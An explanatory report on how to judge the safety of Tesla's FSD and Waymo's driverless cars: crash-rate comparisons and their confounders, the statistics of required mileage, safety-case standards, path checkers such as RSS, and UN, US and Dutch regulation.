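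Most of the sevenfold difference remains when a person drives the Tesla. TeslaMagz reports that manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, have one major collision every 2.3 million miles, which is 3.3 times as far as the US average. Cars using FSD went 2.2 times as far as those manually driven Teslas, and only that factor of 2.2 could be due to FSD.

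The factor of 3.3 comes partly from comparing different kinds of crash. Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or a similar single-use restraint fires in its own car. For the US average, Tesla says it used a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, and counted all the vehicles involved. A car with only a dented door therefore counts if the other car was towed. Tesla chose this sample because it found the alternatives even less comparable. Waymo's benchmark illustrates the effect of such choices, since its human crash rate is 50% higher when an airbag in any vehicle counts than when only the car's own airbags do.

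Tesla's US average also covers a much older fleet, but age is probably a smaller factor. In the Swiss Re comparison, people driving recent models had only about 14% to 20% fewer claims than drivers in general, whereas manually driven Teslas have 70% fewer major collisions than Tesla's US average. Some of the remaining difference may be due to who buys Teslas and where they drive them.

Tesla has no national figures that split collisions between highways and other roads as its own figures do, so it applied the split from its manually driven cars to the US average. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way. Both benchmarks are therefore based partly on Tesla's own data, although they look independent.

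### Roads, drivers and supervision

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids most of these problems. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, makes this comparison by type of road. Between January and October 2025, cars using FSD in North America had 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local streets. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months auditing the data with Tesla.

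The results need to be split by road type because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If both groups had 0.2 collisions per million miles on highways and 0.6 on other roads, the FSD group's overall rate would be 16% lower, even though its rate was the same on each type of road.

Even on the same road, drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't control for weather, time of day, traffic or difficult situations such as roadworks. If drivers switch FSD off in fog, the crashes that follow count as manual. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. This covers most last-moment takeovers, but if a driver takes over ten seconds before a crash because the car is heading into danger, the crash counts as manual.

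The rates also reflect FSD and a supervising driver working together. Suppose FSD caused every recorded collision, and drivers prevented nine out of ten of the collisions it would have caused. Without them, its rate would be 1.9 per million miles instead of 0.19, more than four times the rate of manually driven Teslas. Nobody outside Tesla knows what proportion drivers actually prevent. Supervision can also fail. The IIHS warns that its monotony tires drivers and that many of them trust such systems too much.

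Tesla's European evidence includes 793,000 miles logged by its own test drivers, with no collisions caused by FSD's performance. At the North American rate for manually driven Teslas, that distance would produce only about 0.3 major collisions, so having none is unremarkable. EVWire reports that Tesla has since added data from about 70,000 European customers, collected between April and August 2026. The customer data better represent ordinary use, although these drivers also chose when to switch the system on.

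### The senators' letter

In May 2026 Reuters reported that researchers objected to Tesla's use of airbag crashes and older cars in its comparisons. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026) reports that on 15 June the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA, calling the analysis behind Tesla's statistics "weak and misleading". They asked whether the agency had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data, and wanted an answer by 7 July. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

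Tesla concedes on its website that its US average depends on assumptions that could skew it either way, but argues that the comparison within its own fleet is the most valid one and makes the benefit "clear and undeniable". The safety researcher Philip Koopman had already criticised the November 2025 figures in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calling Tesla's document "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis". The comparison within the fleet deserves more credit than that, but it supports a claim about supervised driving that is far smaller than the one Tesla advertises.

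Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that a Tesla manager told Swedish officials that FSD could save 32,000 lives, a figure that assumes every vehicle in the United States becomes a Tesla using FSD. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

### How many miles are enough

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe fleet needs a long record to prove itself. If a fleet has λ deaths per mile on average, the probability of no deaths in m miles is e^(−λm). To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the fleet must drive far enough without a death to bring this probability down to 0.05:

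m = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.00 / λ

In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Each death would raise the number of miles required. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation well known in 2016.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
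|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's total mileage is just short of the figure in the first row, but the company doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. It counts about three crashes with either, and says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a significant result on deaths alone. The national rate is also hard to compare with Waymo's record, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved.

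A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If its true death rate were 80% below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so a comparison based on them takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet could show that its rate was lower by driving 800,000 miles without one.

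Tesla's driverless robotaxis are only just reaching that scale. TechRadar reported that they had driven one million unsupervised miles when the Cybercab entered service in September. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be 3.0 injury crashes per million miles, barely below the human benchmark of 3.25 in Austin. To show a rate below Waymo's 0.52 in the same city, Tesla would need about 5.8 million miles without an injury crash. To show a serious-injury rate below the human one, it would need about 18 million miles without a serious injury.

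All these calculations assume that the rate stays constant, but a software update can change how every car in the fleet drives. Waymo drives roughly 16 million miles a month. If it released new software monthly, each version would have about 11 injury crashes at its current rate, compared with 60 for human drivers over the same distance. Eleven crashes are enough to detect a large increase in the injury crash rate, but at the national death rate the same distance would produce only 0.17 deaths, too few to detect a similar change in deaths.

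Waymo pools all its software versions to get more precise estimates, which can hide a bad version. If next month's software crashed as often as human drivers do, the pooled reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to about 78%. Faults that cause no crashes wouldn't affect the figures at all. For example, the 2025 release that made Waymo's cars pull away from stopped school buses led to no known collisions. Tesla's figures have the same limitation, since none of those above covers version 15 of FSD, which has a much larger network.

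### Whether crash rates can decide between the designs

Waymo and Tesla both publish how often airbags fire in their own cars, but the rates in the table are not directly comparable because Tesla's also include other one-use restraints.

| Driver | Roads | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no human driver | City streets in five areas | 0.05 |
| People on the streets where Waymo operates | The same | 1.06 |
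| Tesla FSD with a supervising driver | All roads, mostly highways | 0.19 |
| People driving Teslas with active safety features | All roads | 0.43 |

Waymo's crash rate is about a quarter of Tesla's, even though no one in the car can correct its mistakes. The fleets differ in maps, software, remote help and operating area as well as lidar, and Tesla's customers drive at motorway speeds, at which a crash is more likely to fire an airbag. Each of these differences could account for part of the gap, and comparing only two fleets can't show how much of it is due to lidar.

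To isolate one cause, a company would have to change it and keep everything else the same.

| Question | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does lidar help? | Lidar data, in training as well as driving | Cars, map, type of network, streets |
| Does an HD map help? | Whether the software receives the map | Sensors, type of network, streets |
| Does end-to-end training help? | How the parts learn | Sensors, map, training data |
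| How much does a supervisor prevent? | Whether a person can take over | The whole driving system and its routes |
| How much does remote help prevent? | Whether staff can advise the car | The whole driving system and its routes |
| How much depends on the operating area? | Streets and weather | The whole driving system |

The company would assign each trip to one version at random, so that both met the same traffic and weather. The distance required depends on the size of the effect. If the two versions have r₁ and r₂ injury crashes per million miles, the distance each must drive, in millions of miles, is about

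m = 7.85 · (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Starting from Waymo's rate of 0.67, detecting a doubling would take 35 million miles per version, or between four and five months if Waymo divided its whole fleet between the two. Detecting an increase of a quarter would take about 420 million miles per version, or more than four years, and the software would be obsolete long before then.

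No responsible company would deploy a driverless version it expected to be worse, so most such trials would need supervising drivers, who would prevent many of the crashes the trial was meant to count. Researchers could instead count near misses, which are much more common. In Tesla's data on 163 million highway lane changes with FSD, automatic emergency braking activated 1,385 times, and there were no major collisions. But emergency braking is a poor measure for comparing sensors, because a camera-only car doesn't brake for what its cameras miss.

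Waymo has run some comparisons privately. Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end designs had fallen short of the company's safety standard for a service of its size. Without the test results, outsiders can't judge whether they fell short because of the design or because of how well Waymo built it.

Carmakers may already have the data for a natural experiment on how sensors affect crash rates. When Tesla dropped radar in 2021, it delivered otherwise similar cars with and without radar within a short period, though it also changed the software. Huawei supplies Chinese carmakers with systems both with and without lidar. Crash rates for the two Huawei versions, matched by car model, road and weather, would be better evidence about lidar than any comparison between Waymo and Tesla, if analysts also accounted for differences in software and in who buys the more expensive version.

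## What can be assured about each approach

A fleet has to drive for months before its crash rate can be measured, but a developer has to decide before release whether new software is safe enough. Developers usually justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets, in this weather, at up to 65 km/h". Engineers divide it into narrower claims until a test, a calculation or an audit can support each one, and they have to explain why the narrower claims together justify the broad one. A test in which a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians supports a claim about pedestrians in general only if it included children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes at night. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance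 of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds its case with Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers also record reasons why a claim might be false, called "defeaters", and try to answer each one.

### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the oldest of the four main standards, deals with malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3), where higher is worse. The total determines how strict the development process must be, from level A for a total of 7 to level D for 10. Losing the steering at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If a supervising driver could usually cope with a fault, its controllability rating might fall to 2. In a robotaxi nobody can take over, so the same fault needs a stricter process. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes two further measures, transferability and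 predictability, to extend controllability to such cars.

A car can also enter a closed lane when every computer is working and the software behaves as it learned to in training. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists ambiguous sensor data, uncertain planning and foreseeable misuse among the standard's subjects. Tesla's crashes in fog and Waymo's flooded-road incident would fall under it.

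| Standard | Main question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if a part malfunctions? | The camera computer crashes as the car approaches the cones |
| ISO 21448 | What if everything works as designed but isn't good enough? | The software detects the cones but doesn't recognise that they close the lane |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | What supports the claims about learned parts? | The training data contain few closures at night |
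| UL 4600 | Is the whole safety case complete and convincing? | Nobody has explained how the company would notice repeated entries |

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as an adaptation of the two older standards to AI. UL 4600 gives reviewers a structure for examining the evidence and doesn't prescribe a design or a particular test.

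According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), ISO 21448 and UL 4600 also set out frameworks for measuring coverage, the share of relevant situations that the tests include. Full coverage cannot be achieved. Describing a situation by just eight features with five possible values each gives 390,625 combinations. A learned planner may also react to a feature that nobody listed, as PlanT 2.0 did when it relied on cones to recognise roadworks.

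### Where each design fits badly

ISO 26262 requires evidence for each software component, including written safety requirements and tests of separate units. This suits a modular pipeline, where a requirement might state the distance at which the detector must find a traffic cone. For a monolithic model, the only obvious requirement is "drive safely", which is too broad for a unit test.

Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), writing from the viewpoint of their employer, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, state in *ADAS L2 developments* that end-to-end systems "cannot fully fulfil current regulatory frameworks". Engineers sometimes can't hold such a system to a specific numerical limit, and traditional tests assume that a car will respond the same way each time.

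Retraining a monolithic network on more examples of roadworks changes weights that may also affect how the car responds to cyclists, so every earlier test result may no longer hold. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one kind of situation is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Testing 1,000 kinds of situation to that standard would take about three million runs after every update.

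A large company can run that many simulations. It is harder to know whether the simulator is accurate enough and whether the 1,000 kinds include the behaviour that changed. Modular software has a milder form of the problem. For example, an update to Waymo's prediction software made its cars pull away from stopped school buses.

A map-based system has a different weakness, because its map affects safety and changes after engineers have approved the software. Suppose each kilometre of road changes on average once every two years, and the fleet takes two days to correct the map. About 2/730 of the map, or 0.27%, is then wrong at any time. Cutting the delay to two hours reduces this to about 0.01%, but the remaining errors will cluster at roadworks, where people are working on foot.

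The safety case therefore needs requirements for the map's accuracy, completeness and age, and a check on every update. Waymo's collision with a utility pole showed why, because the car's map did not meet the company's own specifications. A car without an HD map formally avoids these requirements, but its network may have memorised street layouts, and no auditor can check how old those are.

### Arguing that a car will not enter a closed lane

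To be testable, the claim "the car will not enter a closed lane" needs an exception for when police direct traffic into the lane. It also needs a scope, such as freeways in a particular state. The table compares the evidence that could then support the claim for each of two designs.

| Narrower claim | Modular car with an HD map | Monolithic camera-based car |
|---|---|---|
| The car has notice of planned closures | Records of how fast closures reach the HD map | Records of how fast they reach the navigation map |
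| It recognises a closure when it arrives | Detection rates on recorded cones and signs | Indirect evidence from readable side outputs, if it has any |
| It stays out of a closure it has recognised | Simulated tests of the planner alone | Only tests of the whole system, from images to path |
| An update has not made it worse | Tests of the changed parts, then of the whole | All the tests again |
| It leaves safely if it does get in | Staged and simulated entries | The same |

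For the modular car, the first three rows combine into a limit on the chance of entering a closure:

P(entry) ≤ P(not on map) · P(not detected | not on map) + P(entry | closure known)

Suppose 30% of closures are missing from the map when the car arrives, the sensors and software miss 1 in 1,000 of those, and the planner enters 1 in 10,000 of the closures reported to it. The car then enters at most 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0004 of all closures, or one in 2,500.

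To support the detection figure with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 recorded closures without a miss. The planner figure requires about 30,000 simulated runs without an entry. For a monolithic car, the developer could demonstrate the same overall rate directly with about 7,500 closures, fewer tests in total. The modular car's advantage is that developers can test its detector on recorded images alone and its planner without images. A second advantage is that the detection results remain valid if engineers change only the planner. End-to-end training weakens this second advantage because it can change all the parts together.

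The calculation is only as accurate as its conditional probabilities. Closures missing from the map are often sudden, such as a crash scene with two flares and a police car. A detector tested on planned roadworks may miss far more than 1 in 1,000 of these closures. The last term can also be larger than engineers expect, as Waymo's roadworks entries suggest.

Engineers can strengthen the safety argument for a monolithic design by adding checks outside the network. For example, the navigation software can exclude any route through a ramp that the road authority has listed as closed, and engineers can test this check as they would any ordinary code. The check doesn't cover closures missing from the list.

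### The dispute over readable outputs

Waymo argues that a car needs structure inside the learned system too. In December 2025 it said its model's readable outputs allow checks of correctness and safety while the car is driving. Understanding AI notes that these outputs also let engineers test parts of the system separately. In August 2026 Waymo called its onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car on the road cannot start over when this happens.

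General Motors takes a similar position. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, accepts that rules around an end-to-end network make it safer, but argues that engineers still can't easily inspect or validate what happens inside the network. GM's design feeds learned features, readable objects and a map into the part that generates the path. Agarwal gives no test results, and GM, like Waymo, is defending a design it has already chosen.

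Tesla and Wayve reply mainly that their networks can also produce readable outputs, and that the companies can test the whole system in learned simulators on many more dangerous situations than any test fleet would meet. Simulator testing is a good reply because a driving system ultimately has to be judged by how it drives, but the simulator may lack the same rare events that are missing from the network's training data.

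A network can mark a closed lane correctly in its readable output and still plan a path into it, so the output is limited evidence that the path is safe. Suppose that in 1,000 tests, the network marks the closure in 990 and its path avoids the closure in 990. If the same ten tests fail both ways, a missing mark is a useful warning of a bad path. If no test fails both ways, the car drove into ten closures that it had marked correctly. Developers would need to publish how often the two failures coincide, and neither Tesla nor Wayve has done so.

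Even perfect agreement would not show whether the path depends on the closure. To find out, engineers have to remove the cones from the scene, keep everything else the same, and see whether the path changes. They can also alter the network's internal features directly. Fail2Drive's paired routes come close to the first test.

The same doubt applies to Waymo. Its path generator receives learned features as well as readable objects, so the path may depend on something no engineer can read. Waymo's readable outputs are more valuable, though, because another part of the system can act on them. If a checker rejects every path that crosses a listed obstacle, the list affects where the car goes, whatever the path generator used.

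It is unclear how independent that checker is. Waymo calls it separate and independent, but also describes it as AI-based, so it needs its own safety case. The model that generates the path also produces signals for checking it. The driving software, the simulator and the "Critic" that grades the driving all derive from one foundation model. Models with a common origin may miss the same errors, although Waymo says a good critic stops the driver from "grading its own homework". The company hasn't published how many bad paths its checker catches or misses.

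### Checking the planned path

Checking a path is easier than finding one, which is the argument for using a checker. A small program can determine whether a path crosses an occupied cell or a kerb, and engineers can write precise requirements for that program. A checker can be used with a monolithic network as well as a modular one.

A checker's value depends on where the errors come from. Suppose a planner proposes one dangerous path every 10,000 km, and the checker catches 99% of them. One dangerous path then gets through every million km. But if half the dangerous paths arise because perception missed an object, and the checker uses the same perception, it can't catch that half, and one gets through about every 20,000 km. A checker with its own sensor or its own detection software would do much better.

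An intervention can also do harm, as when UniAD's classical planning step moved paths away from obstacles and into kerbs.

The best-known rules for such a checker come from Mobileye. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published them in 2017 as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

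Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes at B, the hardest it reasonably could. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 30 + 1 + 85.3 − 56.3, or about 60 m. If a wet road halves both braking rates, the distance rises to 89 m, so the checker needs an input that indicates whether the road is wet.

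RSS has similar rules for cars side by side, junctions and hidden road users. If everyone follows the rules and the assumptions hold, nobody causes a collision. This is a mathematical guarantee, which no amount of test driving can provide, but it doesn't cover errors in the car's measurements. If a pitch error makes a vehicle 50 m away seem to be 70 m away, the checker will approve a gap that is 10 m too short. If the camera software misses the vehicle completely, the checker has no distance to check.

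The assumptions can fail too. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, and the car behind would have needed a gap of about 116 m. A larger B would cover more such cases but leave gaps so long that other drivers would keep cutting in. The IEEE 2846 standard gives developers a common way to state these assumptions, including what other road users can reasonably be expected to do.

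### Noticing trouble and stopping

A car could be more careful if its software detected that a scene was unlike its training data. One common method compares the network's internal features for the scene, x, with their average in training, μ:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If D exceeds a threshold, the car slows or requests help.

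Setting the threshold is difficult. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 does so 36 times an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row removes many of these false alarms but delays the response. The detector also measures unfamiliarity rather than danger, so it may flag a harmless carnival float and miss a stopped car in fog. If it uses the same camera features as the planner, it might also fail to flag the photograph of a road that fooled the learned systems in Fail2Drive.

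Degradation detection is easier to turn into a testable requirement. A developer could require that the car begin to slow within one second whenever its cameras can no longer detect a stopped car within the stopping distance. Testers could check this with a target at a known distance in artificial fog. Tesla's late alerts suggest that its earlier detectors would have failed such a test.

A car that detects a problem still needs to reach a safe state, usually a stop. The new UN rules for automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition" for this state. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a system which relies on a person to take over must reach it by itself if the person doesn't respond.

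Stopping is not always safe. A car that halts in the middle lane of a freeway at night may be hit from behind, and a blackout can stop many robotaxis at once. In September 2026 Britain submitted a paper to the UN working group with open questions about how to define this condition and assess its risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues vehicle regulation papers.

After release, developers can monitor warning signs that are more common than crashes. An October 2026 European Commission paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in recorded human driving. An indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen normal drive 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This can help developers spot a bad software version early, though an indicator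 based on human crashes may miss mistakes that only software makes.

### What regulators require

The United States has no federal approval process for driving software. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well a car drives itself. NHTSA acts mostly after cars are on the road, through investigations and recalls. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it seeks to extend the duty to report crashes, with modifications. Some states, including California, also require permits.

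NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Until there is a binding rule, a US company can choose how much of its safety case to write and whether to show it to anyone.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country in the second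 group is expected to start adopting some or all of the text, or explain why not.

Under these rules, a car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operational design domain. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, run a safety management system and monitor their cars after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair explained that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance figure.

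This flexibility suits both designs, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. Some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, according to a British paper from September. Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

Supervised driving falls under a separate UN rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Its specific limits caused the difficulty with end-to-end software that Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe. Under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, a manufacturer can get an exemption for new technology if it explains the conflict with existing rules and proves, with test results, that the car is at least as safe as those rules would have made it.

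### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

RDW used this route when it approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports 18 months of testing, 1.6 million km of European driving and more than 400 requirements. Major collisions are so rare that this distance alone cannot show that the system is as safe as the rules require. RDW's procedure also includes an audit of the company, checks of its simulation tools, track tests and a driving examination on public roads.

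The evidence is hard to judge from outside because, according to Popa, RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, adds that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a €365,000 bill. This pressure doesn't prove that RDW gave way, but outsiders can't check whether it did without seeing the review.

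RDW also warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. The North American crash figures that Tesla presents to European regulators are therefore weaker evidence about the European version, and the American crashes in fog don't show how that version behaves.

The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected within a week of the approval. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to change how far the system may exceed the speed limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the margin fell from 50% to 10%. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. Engineers can impose this kind of limit on an end-to-end system from outside,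 provided that the car has the speed limit for the road.

The approval at first applies only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries can accept it. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), said in June that it was assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions. Germany's transport minister has backed quick approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Member states may vote on 15 December on the system, which Tesla now calls "Tesla Assisted Driving" (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*).

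### Britain, China and the question of architecture

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and makes an authorised company responsible for how each one drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. China told the UN working party in January 2026 that its national rule for automated driving builds on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. China has so far allowed Tesla's supervised system only on a limited basis, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026).

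The UN rules, US federal standards and Britain's Act don't require lidar, an HD map or any particular software architecture. *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), by Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, describes the UN approach as "technology neutral". Neutral rules can still favour one design. Regulation 171 doesn't mention monolithic networks, but its limits led Tesla to use the Article 39 exemption procedure. Ford also used Article 39 for a hands-off motorway system, so end-to-end software isn't the only kind that has needed an exemption.

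Regulators are discussing whether the rules for driverless cars need to change. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems. It cited flexible responses and less dependence on HD maps as benefits, but was concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. In a later update, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported a common view that Regulation 185 generally works for end-to-end systems and that they shouldn't be treated as a special case. Governments and companies also agreed that explaining failures matters, and Japan wants to discuss whether that requires amendments or only new guidance.

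The Netherlands has proposed regulating how companies manage their AI, including data, testing and model changes. Companies would then not need a new approval for every model update. Safety would also depend more on each company's own checks, since retraining a network can change how a car behaves in situations the update was not meant to affect.
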